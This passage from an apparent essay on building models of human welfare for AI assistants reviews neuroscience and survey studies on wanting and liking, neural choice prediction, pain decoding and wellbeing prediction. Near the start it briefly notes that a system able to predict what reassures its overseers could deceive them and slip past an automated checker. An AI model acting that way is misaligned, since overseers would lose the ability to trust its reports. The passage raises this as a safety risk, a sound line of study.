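A model that reproduced a person closely enough might have a welfare of its own. When Sotala's system is unsure about some way of life, it tries to model how much reward the person would get from living it. To compare a thousand ways for the smoker to quit, it might simulate her withdrawal a thousand times. If functionalists are right and the simulations are detailed enough, they may cause far more suffering than they prevent. If pleasantness is a physical property of brains, a computer running the same simulations might feel nothing. Nobody knows how much detail would be too much, but a model that only predicts her answers to a questionnaire is much less likely to suffer. Hibbard thought that people must accept responsibility for the happiness of the intelligent machines they create, and the same reasoning would extend to any simulated people inside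 them.

The AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant have argued that detailed models of humans also carry safety risks. Knowledge of what triggers the smoker's craving could help her avoid those triggers, but it could also help a company sell her cigarettes. A sparring robot with a model of how much pressure an elbow can take could train an athlete safely or break her arm. A system that can predict what will reassure its overseers could give them false reassurance, and an automated checker built on the same model of human judgement might miss the deception.

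These risks favour using the coarsest model that can do the job. But Sarma and Hay argue that a system with little prior knowledge of people may hurt them while it learns. The right level of detail probably depends on the task. A surgical robot needs a model of anatomy, but an assistant that reminds the smoker to buy nicotine patches doesn't need a model of her dopamine neurons.

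## Laboratory experiments that compare brain signals with behaviour

A recording of the smoker's dopamine neurons would help an assistant only if it revealed something about her that her words, choices and expressions don't. Experiments comparing brain signals with behaviour have mostly used sugar, snacks, small sums of money and painful heat. The results depend heavily on what the signal is used to predict and which behaviour it is compared with.

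### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s many neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure, because rats that lose it stop eating and stop working for rewards. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, suspected that such rats still enjoyed food and had lost only the motivation to get it. With colleagues, they injected rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. In a 1998 review, Berridge and Robinson describe rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. Without tube feeding, these rats would have starved even with food beside them.

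The experimenters trickled sugar water into the rats' mouths and filmed their faces. A normal rat responds to sugar by licking its lips and paws, and to bitter quinine by gaping and shaking its head. Scorers played the film slowly and counted each movement. The rats without dopamine reacted to sugar much as normal rats do. Peciña and colleagues (2003) tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their neurons. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses than normal mice, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it.

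Berridge and Robinson call the two processes "wanting" and "liking", and they use quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. In their theory of addiction, drugs make this pull stronger over time while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The smoker's craving could therefore grow as her enjoyment of cigarettes declined.

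These experiments measured "liking" from behaviour, not from brain signals. The toxin separated two behaviours that usually go together, working for sugar and licking the lips at its taste, and the experimenters took the second as the sign of pleasure. A learner could use this discovery without any brain data, by giving less weight to what people pursue and more to how they react when they get it. It would then be relying on happy faces, as Hibbard proposed. But facial reactions aren't a sure sign of felt pleasure, since rats still make them after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem.

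Researchers also calibrate recordings from single neurons against behaviour. *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* reports recordings from a region that receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. As a session went on, rats chose sugar over water more often, and many neurons in the region responded more to sugar and less to water. The researchers could interpret the change in neural responses because they knew from the rats' choices which drink the rats preferred.

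People can say how much they want or enjoy something, so experiments on humans can add a third measure. In a small study of cocaine users, Leyton and colleagues (2005) used an amino-acid drink that reduces the brain's production of dopamine. The drink weakened craving but not the high the users reported. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found a different result with music. On separate days, they gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo. People reported enjoying music more on the first drug and less on the second, so dopamine may contribute to some human pleasures even if a rat doesn't need it to enjoy sugar.

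Korb and colleagues (2020) came closest to repeating the rodent work in humans. They gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then offered them sweet drinks and gentle touch while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. Both drugs made people put less effort into getting the drinks. Only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions on receiving rewards they liked, which fits the animal results. But neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. A model of their pleasure would therefore show a drop under the opioid blocker if it were trained on their facial reactions but not if it were trained on their answers, and the brain chemistry doesn't show which result is right.

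### Predicting choices from passive responses

Economists sometimes want to know what people would choose when nobody has offered them the choice. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain responses could predict such choices. Participants looked at pictures of snacks in an fMRI scanner without choosing anything, and later chose between pairs of the snacks. Using only the earlier responses, the researchers predicted about six choices in ten correctly, where guessing would get five. They also made predictions for snacks and groups of people that they hadn't used to fit their models.

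Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, scanned people's brains while they chose between foods in different packages, and predicted their choices from the scans with up to 61.2% accuracy. One of the two most predictive regions processes visual information, so part of the useful signal may have reflected how the packages looked.

An assistant that ordered the wrong lunch four days out of ten would be useless. Errors matter less in estimates about a whole population, because an analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it. Suppose that 70% of a town would choose to have a new park, and that a scan identifies each person's preference correctly 60% of the time, whichever it is. The scans will put the share in favour at

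0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

and the analyst can work back from 54% to 70%. The correction magnifies chance variation, though. With 1,000 scans the standard error of the estimate is about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 honest answers to a survey. To match the survey, the analyst would have to scan about 30 times as many people. Scanning at this accuracy makes sense only where people can't answer or have a reason to lie.

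### A public good and a fallible scanner

People have a reason to lie when they share the cost of something that everyone will enjoy. If each member of a group pays in proportion to what she says a park is worth to her, she saves money by understating its value, and the group may fail to build a park that everyone wants. Economists have proved that no rules based only on what people report can meet four conditions at once: the group provides the good exactly when it's worth the cost, honesty is always each member's best strategy, the payments cover the cost, and nobody expects to lose by taking part.

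Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, found a way round this result by adding a brain measurement. A simplified version of their rules shows why the measurement can be poor. Suppose that lying would save someone $1, and that she pays a fine *F* whenever her report differs from a scanner's prediction. If the scanner is right 60% of the time, it contradicts 60% of false reports and 40% of honest ones. Lying therefore adds

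0.6*F* − 0.4*F* = 0.2*F*

to her expected fines, and any fine above $5 makes honesty the better strategy. At 51% accuracy the fine would have to exceed $50, and at 50% no fine would work. Honest people also pay the fine 40% of the time, so the rules have to give enough money back to make taking part worthwhile.

In the main experiment, ten people each played 50 rounds while lying in a scanner. At the start of a round, each player saw on a screen what an abstract public good was worth to her, which was either low ($2 or less) or high ($8 or more). The good cost $5 per group member. An algorithm predicted from her brain's response to that screen whether her value was low or high. She then reported a low or high value, and her tax depended on both the report and the algorithm's prediction.

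Players with high values reported them honestly 99.5% of the time, and players with low values 96.5% of the time. On average, the groups gained 93% of what they could have gained if everyone's value had been public. In theory, the best possible rules without brain data would have achieved 23%.

In an earlier calibration experiment on 14 people, the scanner's algorithm was right 60% of the time, and Krajbich and colleagues told the players this. In the main experiment it was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, only one and a half standard errors above guessing. Under the rules of the game, accuracy must exceed 55% for every player to benefit from being honest, and 60% for every player to benefit from taking part. The players got no feedback during the game, and they guessed afterwards that the algorithm had been right 64% of the time. Their honesty depended on this belief,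 so a scanner that didn't work might have produced the same behaviour for as long as people trusted it.

The method can also use signals other than brain data. Krajbich's doctoral thesis proves that any informative signal of value can overcome the impossibility result, and the 2009 paper suggests pupil size or facial muscle activity as cheaper candidates. In a Caltech announcement, Krajbich's co-author Antonio Rangel imagined scanning a random sample of people, instead of holding a vote, to decide whether a new highway was worth building.

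Measuring the value of a highway would be much harder than measuring values in the laboratory game, where the experimenters assigned the values and showed them on a screen. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) studied real public goods, such as environmental protection, using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells. The study examined brain regions whose activity tracks how much people value almost every other kind of good that researchers have tested. But people's stated values for environmental proposals didn't correlate with activity in these regions, either for individuals or for the group. In some participants, the stated values correlated instead with activity in a region associated with cognitive control and changes of strategy.

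The brain's usual value signal may not cover things like clean air. Or the survey answers may not have been valuations, because people were working out what a good citizen ought to say. Khaw and colleagues could have told these explanations apart if they had known what the proposals were actually worth to each person, but that is what both measures were meant to estimate.

### Forecasting what markets choose

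Some researchers have scanned the brains of small groups to forecast what much larger groups will buy or fund. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they considered 36 documentary projects that were raising money on the website Kickstarter. Participants saw a picture and description of each project and decided whether to contribute from $5 they had received. One decision, picked at random, was carried out with real money. Weeks later, 18 of the projects had reached their funding targets and 18 had failed.

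The participants' ratings of the projects predicted 86.4% of their own decisions correctly, while activity in selected brain regions predicted 57.8%. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding the brain data did not improve on the ratings alone. For funding on Kickstarter, brain activity forecast 59.1% of the outcomes correctly, while the group's choices and ratings forecast 52.9%, which is no better than chance. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens contributed to the Kickstarter forecast. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, had helped to predict the participants' own decisions but did not help to forecast funding.

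These are small advantages over a small number of projects. Ten of the 12 projects with a face in the picture were funded, as were two of the 12 with a place and six of the 12 with mostly text. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing at random for the rest, would be expected to get 26 of the 36 right, or 72%. The comparison is biased in favour of this rule, because the rule comes from the same projects it is tested on, and Genevsky and colleagues controlled for the type of picture in their regressions. They also repeated the study with 32 people and another 36 projects, and brain activity correctly forecast 61.1% of the outcomes. Always predicting failure would have been equally accurate, because 22 of those projects failed. The brain model also fitted the outcomes in the replication significantly better than the behavioural model did, which is better evidence than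 its accuracy.

*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for restaurant sales. The researchers analysed scans of 22 customers of a restaurant chain who had looked at 78 dishes from its new menu. The customers had eaten nothing for three hours and knew they would get a voucher for one of the dishes they accepted. The researchers compared activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, with a year of sales at the chain's 47 restaurants. When they used these customers' own likes and dislikes to locate the relevant area, its activity had a correlation of 0.28 with sales. When they used two definitions of the area from earlier research, the correlations were smaller and not significant.

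A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in sales. A model with the dishes' prices and weights, the customers' choices and their survey answers had an R² of 0.28, and adding the brain signal raised it to 0.33. Both R² values partly reflect differences between categories of dish. The researchers calculated both values on the 78 dishes they had used to fit the models, so the gain might be smaller on new dishes.

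A sample's choices forecast a market badly when the sample differs from that market, but its brain signals may be less affected by the difference. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, reused brain scans from the crowdfunding study and from another study in which people could watch or skip online videos. They recruited 2,956 people online to choose between the film projects and 992 to say which videos they would keep watching. They divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members matched the scanned participants in age, education, employment and other characteristics.

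In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned participants' choices forecast the choices of the best-matched quarter but not the worst-matched quarter, while their accumbens activity forecast both about equally well. In the video experiment, the participants' brain activity forecast both quarters, and their behaviour forecast neither. The table lists these results with those of the earlier studies. Its brain columns for the 2017 and 2025 studies use several regions, and its behavioural column for restaurant sales also includes price and weight.

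| Study and target | Measure | Behaviour or ratings | Brain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevsky and colleagues (2017): participants' own funding decisions | Accuracy | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Same study: funding on Kickstarter | Accuracy | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Kislov and colleagues: a year of restaurant sales | R² | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Genevsky and colleagues (2025): film projects, best-matched quarter | R² | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
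| Same study: film projects, worst-matched quarter | R² | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Same study: videos, best-matched quarter | R² | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Same study: videos, worst-matched quarter | R² | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Genevsky and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the value of an option *o* to a person *i* into a part that people share and a part peculiar to her:

*U*(*i*, *o*) = *V*shared(*o*) + *V*own(*i*, *o*)

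They suggest that the accumbens responds early and mostly to the shared part, and that the medial prefrontal cortex then brings in personal considerations. Suppose a film's description is worth +1 to almost everyone at first sight. Students in the scanner then subtract 2 because they are short of money, while older people online add 1 because the subject matters to them. The students refuse to pay and the older people contribute, so the students' first reactions correctly predict the older people's decision, but their choices do not. Consistent with this, participants' accumbens responses to the same projects were more alike than their prefrontal responses.

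The video results fit this explanation less well. If the only problem were that the participants were unrepresentative, their behaviour should still have forecast the choices of people like them, and it didn't. The two groups also did slightly different tasks, since the online group watched 15 seconds of each video and then said whether they would continue. The "markets" were paid online panels, whose preferences correlated only weakly with outcomes on the real websites (0.12 for the film projects and 0.24 for the videos).

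An assistant serves a particular person, while a market forecaster predicts what people will do in aggregate. If the accumbens signal forecasts well because it leaves out what is peculiar to each person, it also leaves out much of what an assistant needs to know. The student who turned down the film needed the money, and a system that acted on her first reaction would have spent it.

None of these studies measured whether people were better off, either. Kislov and colleagues counted dishes sold but did not measure whether diners enjoyed them or whether the meals were healthy. If the accumbens signal reflects "wanting", its forecasts may even be most accurate for products that people crave but don't enjoy much.

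### Decoding pain

Pain is a more promising target, because almost everyone agrees that it is bad for the person who has it. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager and colleagues (2013) ran four experiments on 114 healthy adults, most of whom felt heat on the arm in a scanner. In the first experiment, with 20 people, an algorithm learned a pattern of activity across the brain that predicted how much pain they reported. The researchers used this pattern to distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth, and from expecting or remembering pain. They correctly classified at least 94% of the painful cases (sensitivity) and at least 94% of the others (specificity).

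The pattern also worked on people whose data had not been used to train it. In a second group of 33, it separated painful heat from warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity. In a third group, 40 people who had recently gone through a break-up looked at photographs of their former partners. The pattern distinguished their response to the photographs from physical pain less well, with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. In the last group, an opioid painkiller greatly weakened the brain response.

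These figures are far better than those for snacks or films, partly because the task was easier. Anyone in the scanner could have said whether the probe was painfully hot or pleasantly warm, and the algorithm had learned from the reports of people who did. The scan adds little to asking a healthy adult who can speak and has no reason to lie, but it may help with people who can't answer.

In a later study, Woo and colleagues (2015) asked people to imagine the heat as blistering, or as a pleasant warmth on a cold day. This changed how much pain they reported but had little effect on the pattern. A different pathway, linking the nucleus accumbens with the prefrontal cortex, accounted for the change in reported pain. Unless the reports are wrong, the pattern isn't a complete measure of felt pain. It may track the part of pain that depends most directly on the signal from the skin. An assistant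 that relied on it alone could overlook suffering that comes from fear, or relief that comes from reassurance.

### Inferring a state from an active region

Russell Poldrack, a psychologist, described a common mistake in the interpretation of scans in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006). Experimenters usually put people in a mental state and observe which regions become active. Reasoning backwards, from an active region to a mental state, is what Poldrack calls reverse inference. How good the inference is depends on how often the region is active when the state is absent. If *M* is the mental state and *A* is the activity, Bayes' theorem gives

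P(*M* | *A*) = P(*A* | *M*)P(*M*) / [P(*A* | *M*)P(*M*) + P(*A* | not *M*)P(not *M*)]

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of brain-imaging experiments, the area was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If someone began with even odds that a task involved language, seeing activity there would raise the probability to only 69%.

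Many brain regions that respond to painful stimuli also respond to anything sudden or important, though researchers once called them the "pain matrix". Salomons and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born unable to feel pain while applying stimuli that most people find painful. These regions responded much as they did in healthy volunteers. A welfare model that treated this activity as pain would therefore have recorded pain that the two people did not feel.

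The forecasting studies rely on a reverse inference when they call the accumbens signal an emotional reaction. Kislov and colleagues note that the ventral striatum is involved in anticipating rewards, learning their value and responding to them with pleasure, and that its parts differ in chemistry and connections. They add that studies associate experienced pleasure more consistently with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In some of their own models, more activity there was associated with lower sales. Concluding from this that people buy what they anticipate and not what they enjoy would be another reverse inference.

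A trained decoder avoids the worst of the problem if researchers test it on the states it might confuse with its target, as Wager and colleagues did with warmth, anticipation, memory and heartbreak. Its error rates still apply only to the conditions they tested. Nobody can list every state the smoker might be in, so an assistant that used such a decoder all day would constantly apply it outside those conditions. If accumbens activity predicts sales, forecasters can use it without knowing which mental state it reflects. The interpretation matters only when someone wants to call that state good or bad for people.

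### What response times can do

Many comparisons between brain and behaviour leave out how long people take to decide, which is easy to record. People usually choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options are close. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed Strength of Preference*, tested how much response times reveal about individuals. Even when everyone chose the same option, they could use response times to rank people by how strongly they preferred it and to predict their other choices. Response times also helped predict who would choose differently when given the same choice again. Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated people's preferences from response times alone.

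In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times can reveal preferences that choices alone do not. Let *v* be how much better smoking seems to a smoker than abstaining each time she decides. She smokes whenever *v* is positive, but she prefers smoking only if the average of *v* is positive. If *v* is +1 on 90 occasions out of 100 and −12 on the other ten, she smokes 90% of the time, yet the average is −0.3, so she prefers to abstain. An observer who knows only how often she smokes can't rule this out without assuming something about how *v* varies.

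Now suppose that she decides faster the further *v* is from zero. The decisions she has made within, say, two seconds are then exactly those in which *v* was further from zero than some threshold θ. The share of occasions on which she has lit up by then is P(*v* > θ), and the share on which she has refused is P(*v* < −θ). The average of *v* adds up the difference between these shares over all thresholds:

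E(*v*) = ∫₀^∞ [P(*v* > θ) − P(*v* < −θ)] dθ

If by every point in time she has lit up at least as often as she has refused, and by some points more often, the integral is positive and she prefers smoking. The observer doesn't need to know how *v* is distributed or exactly how speed depends on it. In the example, her ten refusals would be her fastest decisions, so the condition fails and the observer can't infer from the 90% that she prefers smoking. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the data will sometimes be inconclusive.

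The theorem removes an assumption about random variation, but it still assumes that a fast choice reflects a strong preference. The smoker also lights a cigarette quickly when she does it from habit. If 88 of her 90 cigarettes are habitual, she will probably meet the theorem's condition easily, and an observer who applied it would conclude that she prefers smoking even if her deliberate choices favour abstaining. Response times also can't rule out Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed planner, since a person who quickly chose whatever she liked least would produce the same data. A brain signal that distinguished habit from deliberation could still help, although an experimenter might also detect habit by making cigarettes less rewarding and observing whether she keeps smoking.

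Response times probably remove most of the need for a scanner when measuring how strongly someone prefers one available option to another. A website can record response times for millions of people at almost no cost. They don't directly replace the passive responses that Smith and colleagues used, because a response time requires a choice. They would also be risky to use in the public-goods game, where players who understood the rules could pause on purpose.

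In the forecasting studies, brain data had an advantage over choices and ratings, but neither Genevsky and colleagues (2017, 2025) nor Kislov and colleagues included response times in their behavioural models. In the 2017 experiment, participants looked at each project for eight seconds before they could answer, so many had probably already decided, and their response times would have revealed little. A fairer comparison would let people answer as soon as they were ready, then test whether accumbens activity still improved the forecast for new projects.

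## Population studies of which inputs predict wellbeing

Twin registers, household panels and biobanks hold data on thousands of people, whereas brain-scanning experiments usually involve a few dozen. Researchers can use these larger datasets to compare how well different inputs predict people's ratings of their own lives. Questionnaire answers have predicted these ratings much better than genes, neighbourhoods or brain scans have. But the ratings also come from questionnaires, which may give questionnaire inputs an unfair advantage.

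### Genes, neighbourhoods and self-reports

The Netherlands Twin Register surveys twins and their families every two or three years. Pelt, Habets and colleagues (2024), in *Building machine learning prediction models for well-being using predictors from the exposome*, used ten rounds of its data, from 1991 to 2022, to predict participants' wellbeing as adults. They compared three kinds of input:

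- Genetic: 60 polygenic scores. Each score adds up many genetic variants associated with a trait, such as loneliness or resilience, and gives more weight to variants with larger effects.
- Neighbourhood: 732 measures from official registers, matched to participants' postcodes. They cover housing, incomes, air pollution and green space, among other things.
- Psychosocial: 2,615 variables, mostly survey answers about personality, health, relationships and life events. Mothers answered until their children were about 12, and participants answered for themselves from about 14.

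The target combined two questionnaires, on life satisfaction and happiness, with a ladder on which people rate their lives from 1 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). Participants answered these questions in up to three surveys as adults. Pelt and colleagues used a statistical model to separate each person's lasting level of wellbeing from changes between surveys, and predicted only the lasting level. They trained their algorithms on about four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

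| Input | People in training group | People in test group | R² in test group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 4,755 | 1,119 | −0.007 (−0.026 to 0.010) |
| Neighbourhood | 3,055 | 804 | 0.047 (0.015 to 0.076) |
| Psychosocial | 1,128 | 276 | 0.702 (0.637 to 0.753) |
| Psychosocial and neighbourhood | 868 | 212 | 0.688 (0.606 to 0.750) |
| All three | 556 | 146 | 0.634 (0.490 to 0.728) |

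Fewer people had several kinds of data, so Pelt and colleagues refitted the psychosocial model on these smaller groups to make the comparison fair. Adding genetic or neighbourhood data made no significant difference. Adding both made the predictions slightly worse, but not significantly. The test groups had only 146 or 212 people, so the study would probably have missed a real gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

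A model can rely heavily on a variable that it could easily do without, so lists of "important" inputs can mislead. In the model with psychosocial and neighbourhood data, the number of new social-housing units near a participant's home at about age 12 ranked third among all the variables by one measure of importance, yet the neighbourhood data as a whole did not improve its predictions.

Answers given in adulthood predicted adult wellbeing much better than answers from childhood and adolescence. Answers from ages 3 and 5 didn't significantly predict it. R² was 0.08 for answers from age 7, 0.16 for age 14 and 0.23 for age 16, and it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 for single adult surveys. The shorter gap between the answers and the wellbeing measure probably explains part of this rise. But the rise also coincides with the switch from mothers' answers to participants' own, and the adult surveys supplied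 both the inputs and the wellbeing measure. The figure of 0.702 therefore doesn't show how well a model can forecast people's lives. With answers from childhood and adolescence alone, R² was 0.27.

Genes can still matter to wellbeing even though the polygenic scores failed to predict it. *Wellbeing and brain structure* (Jamshidi, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates that genetic differences account for 17% to 67% of the variation in wellbeing. The common variants that geneticists can measure in large samples account for only about 4% to 9%. Even an ideal score built from those variants would have an R² below 0.1, and real scores do worse because nobody can estimate thousands of tiny effects precisely. An assistant can therefore learn little about a person from these scores today.

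### Brain scans in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a health study of about 500,000 British adults, many of whom have had brain scans. *Population modeling with machine learning can enhance measures of mental health* (Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2021) used its data to predict age, fluid intelligence and neuroticism. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was measured with 13 reasoning questions. Participants reported their neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety, on a 12-item questionnaire.

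The brain data consisted of 2,074 measures of brain volumes, white-matter tracts and how activity in different networks varies together at rest. The other inputs were 86 self-reported variables in five groups: mood and sentiment, age and sex, lifestyle, education, and early life. Dadi and colleagues built the neuroticism models on 3,550 people and tested them on another 3,509. Both samples were somewhat larger for fluid intelligence.

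For neuroticism, the 25 variables on mood and sentiment predicted best, and adding brain scans didn't systematically improve the predictions. For fluid intelligence, two variables on education predicted best, and adding scans improved the predictions by a small but statistically significant amount. Scans helped most with age, which the best models estimated to within about four years on average. Scans alone predicted all three targets better than chance, so they contained some information about neuroticism, but apparently none that the answers about mood didn't already provide.

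Scans helped most in predicting age, a little in predicting scores on an objective ability test, and not at all in predicting self-reported temperament. We would expect this pattern if self-reports have an unfair advantage in predicting other self-reports, or if the features these scans measure are more related to age and ability than to temperament. The study can't separate the two explanations.

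Participants filled in the neuroticism questionnaire on their first visit, in most cases at least five years before the scan. They answered the mood questions at the later visit, so the delay didn't favour those questions. But it does mean that the study tested whether a scan can detect a lasting disposition rather than how someone feels at the time.

Jamshidi and colleagues studied wellbeing itself in 38,982 UK Biobank participants. They scored wellbeing from questions about happiness and about satisfaction with family, friends, health and finances. They tested this score against 245 measures of brain structure and found several statistically significant but tiny associations. In parts of the cerebellum, people whose wellbeing was one standard deviation higher had volumes that were 0.015 to 0.029 standard deviations larger. Squaring the largest figure shows that the association explains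 less than 0.1% of the variation. By comparison, wellbeing had a correlation of −0.10 with an index of local deprivation, which explains about 1%.

Some of the brain associations also shrank when Jamshidi and colleagues adjusted for education, deprivation, smoking, drinking and body weight. The largest one in the cerebellum fell by about half. These figures don't limit what all 245 measures could predict together, since small associations can add up. Testing that would require making predictions for held-out people, as Dadi and colleagues did.

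Associations this small need very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly

N ≈ 7.85 / *r*²

people. For a correlation of 0.03, that is about 8,700. A study that examines 245 brain measures should use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and it then needs about 23,000. Most earlier studies of wellbeing and brain structure had between 50 and 1,000 participants. In a study of 100, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to count as significant, so a study that size could only report a correlation of 0.03 by exaggerating it nearly sevenfold. Jamshidi and colleagues found little consistency among the earlier results, which is what this arithmetic would lead us to expect.

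The arithmetic applies to differences between people. Experiments such as those on pain instead compare the same person's responses to hot and warm probes. These within-person differences are much larger, so a few dozen participants can be enough.

### What surveys predict without asking about feelings

Questionnaires may outperform other inputs partly because they ask about feelings. Researchers can test this by removing those questions. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) did so with surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. With a conventional set of inputs, such as age, health, income and household composition, its best algorithm predicted life satisfaction with an R² of 0.13 or 0.14. Using every survey variable except direct measures of wellbeing and mental health raised R² to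 0.32 in Germany, 0.24 in the United Kingdom and 0.28 in the United States. Adding variables improved prediction far more than replacing ordinary regression with a better algorithm, which raised R² by 0.01 to 0.03.

Oparina and colleagues treat 0.30, or 30% of the variation, as roughly the most that such surveys can achieve. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which limits how well stable facts about them can predict their answers. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6, stable facts can account for at most 60% of the variation in either set, about twice what Oparina and colleagues consider achievable. The rest might come from the weather, a recent quarrel or ticking the wrong box.

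A scan taken while someone answers might detect some of this momentary variation, so brain data could in principle exceed the limit. Detecting it would not have raised the R² in Pelt and colleagues' study, because their target excluded it. Their target was also less noisy, which explains part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.70. If an R² of 0.30 is half of the predictable variation, the same inputs would have an R² of about 0.5 against a noise-free measure of people's lasting wellbeing.

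Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, reached a similar figure in Canada. They started with a 280-item survey and removed the items that made up their wellbeing score or asked people to judge their own psychological state. A model using the remaining 74 items, such as sleep, volunteering and support at work, had an R² of 0.28 across 1,881 people. Its average error was 15.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17.8 for guessing the average for everyone. An assistant using this model would predict a particular user's wellbeing only slightly more accurately than one that assumed she was typical.

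Both studies left some feelings among their inputs. "Worrying a great deal" was among the strongest predictors in the British data, and satisfaction with one's surroundings was among the strongest in the Canadian data.

Phones and wearable devices can record some of these inputs without asking anyone. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who used phone records of sleep, movement and social activity to estimate stress, mood and wellbeing. These records avoid errors of memory and can follow changes from hour to hour that a yearly survey misses. But they mostly describe behaviour, so a good result from sensors would support collecting better behavioural data, not brain data.

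### Predicting what happens later

An assistant that advises people also needs to know how their lives are likely to turn out. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict this, using data from an American study of children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000. They used more than 15,000 variables from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, health and family income. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best procedure using one set of families, and evaluated it on another.

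The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen procedure did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). Outcomes about only the teenager had a median R² of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for those about only a parent.

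Most of the variables contributed almost nothing. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning procedure with a regression on the single best variable and found a median gain of 0.01, rising to 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain for height was larger, about 0.3, but a model with just two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, did nearly as well as the winning procedure.

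The sample may have been too small for so many variables. Cantrell and colleagues have so far analysed 2,121 families, half of those available, and are keeping the other half for a final check. They also note that newer methods or larger datasets might do better. Still, much of what happens to a teenager depends on events after she is nine, such as a parent losing a job or a new teacher taking an interest in her, and a brain scan at nine wouldn't reveal those either. An assistant can partly avoid the problem by updating its model as her life changes.

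### Questionnaires that predict questionnaires

The most predictive adult answers in the Dutch study concerned optimism, loneliness, personality, health and social support, as well as agreement with "feel empty" and "worthless". Saying that you feel empty is nearly the same as saying that you aren't happy, so a model that infers one answer from the other has learned little about what makes a person's life go well.

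Nilsson, Kajonius and colleagues (2026), in *Swedish Well-Being*, report a similar pattern in a survey of 15,068 Swedes. Their wellbeing score combined 13 questions on topics such as happiness, meaning, depression and anxiety. Neuroticism, which overlaps with the score's anxiety questions, was the strongest single predictor, followed by loneliness. Five questions about relationships predicted wellbeing much better than 55 demographic variables. The table shows R² by kind of question, which for the Swedish study is the squared correlation between predicted and actual scores.

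| Study | Inputs | R² on held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues | Demographic variables | 0.21 |
| Oparina and colleagues | All survey variables except wellbeing and mental health | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues | Lifestyle and circumstances | 0.28 |
| Nilsson and colleagues | Five personality traits | 0.38 |
| Nilsson and colleagues | Five questions about relationships | 0.50 |
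| Nilsson and colleagues | All of their inputs | 0.62 |
| Pelt and colleagues | Psychosocial variables, including mental health | 0.70 |

The studies differ in their targets, samples and numbers of questions, so the table is only suggestive. Pelt and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may have inflated their result. They also report that a model without any mental-health variables reached a similar R², which suggests that items like "feel empty" weren't essential. But the remaining adult answers came from the same people who rated their own wellbeing.

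When answering survey questions, some people habitually avoid the ends of a scale, and others like to present themselves well. Nilsson and colleagues cite evidence that the wish to make a good impression accounts for about half of the link between personality and reported wellbeing. A habit that affects both the input and the target makes the two correlate, even if the habit has nothing to do with how people's lives are going.

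An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that real differences in welfare account for 50% of the variation in a wellbeing score, answering habits for 30% and chance for the remaining 20%, and that the three are unrelated. A second questionnaire with the same make-up, but its own chance errors, would have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with the first and so an R² of 0.64. A perfect instrument for measuring welfare would have an R² of only 0.50. Using both would give

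0.5 + 0.3² / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.68

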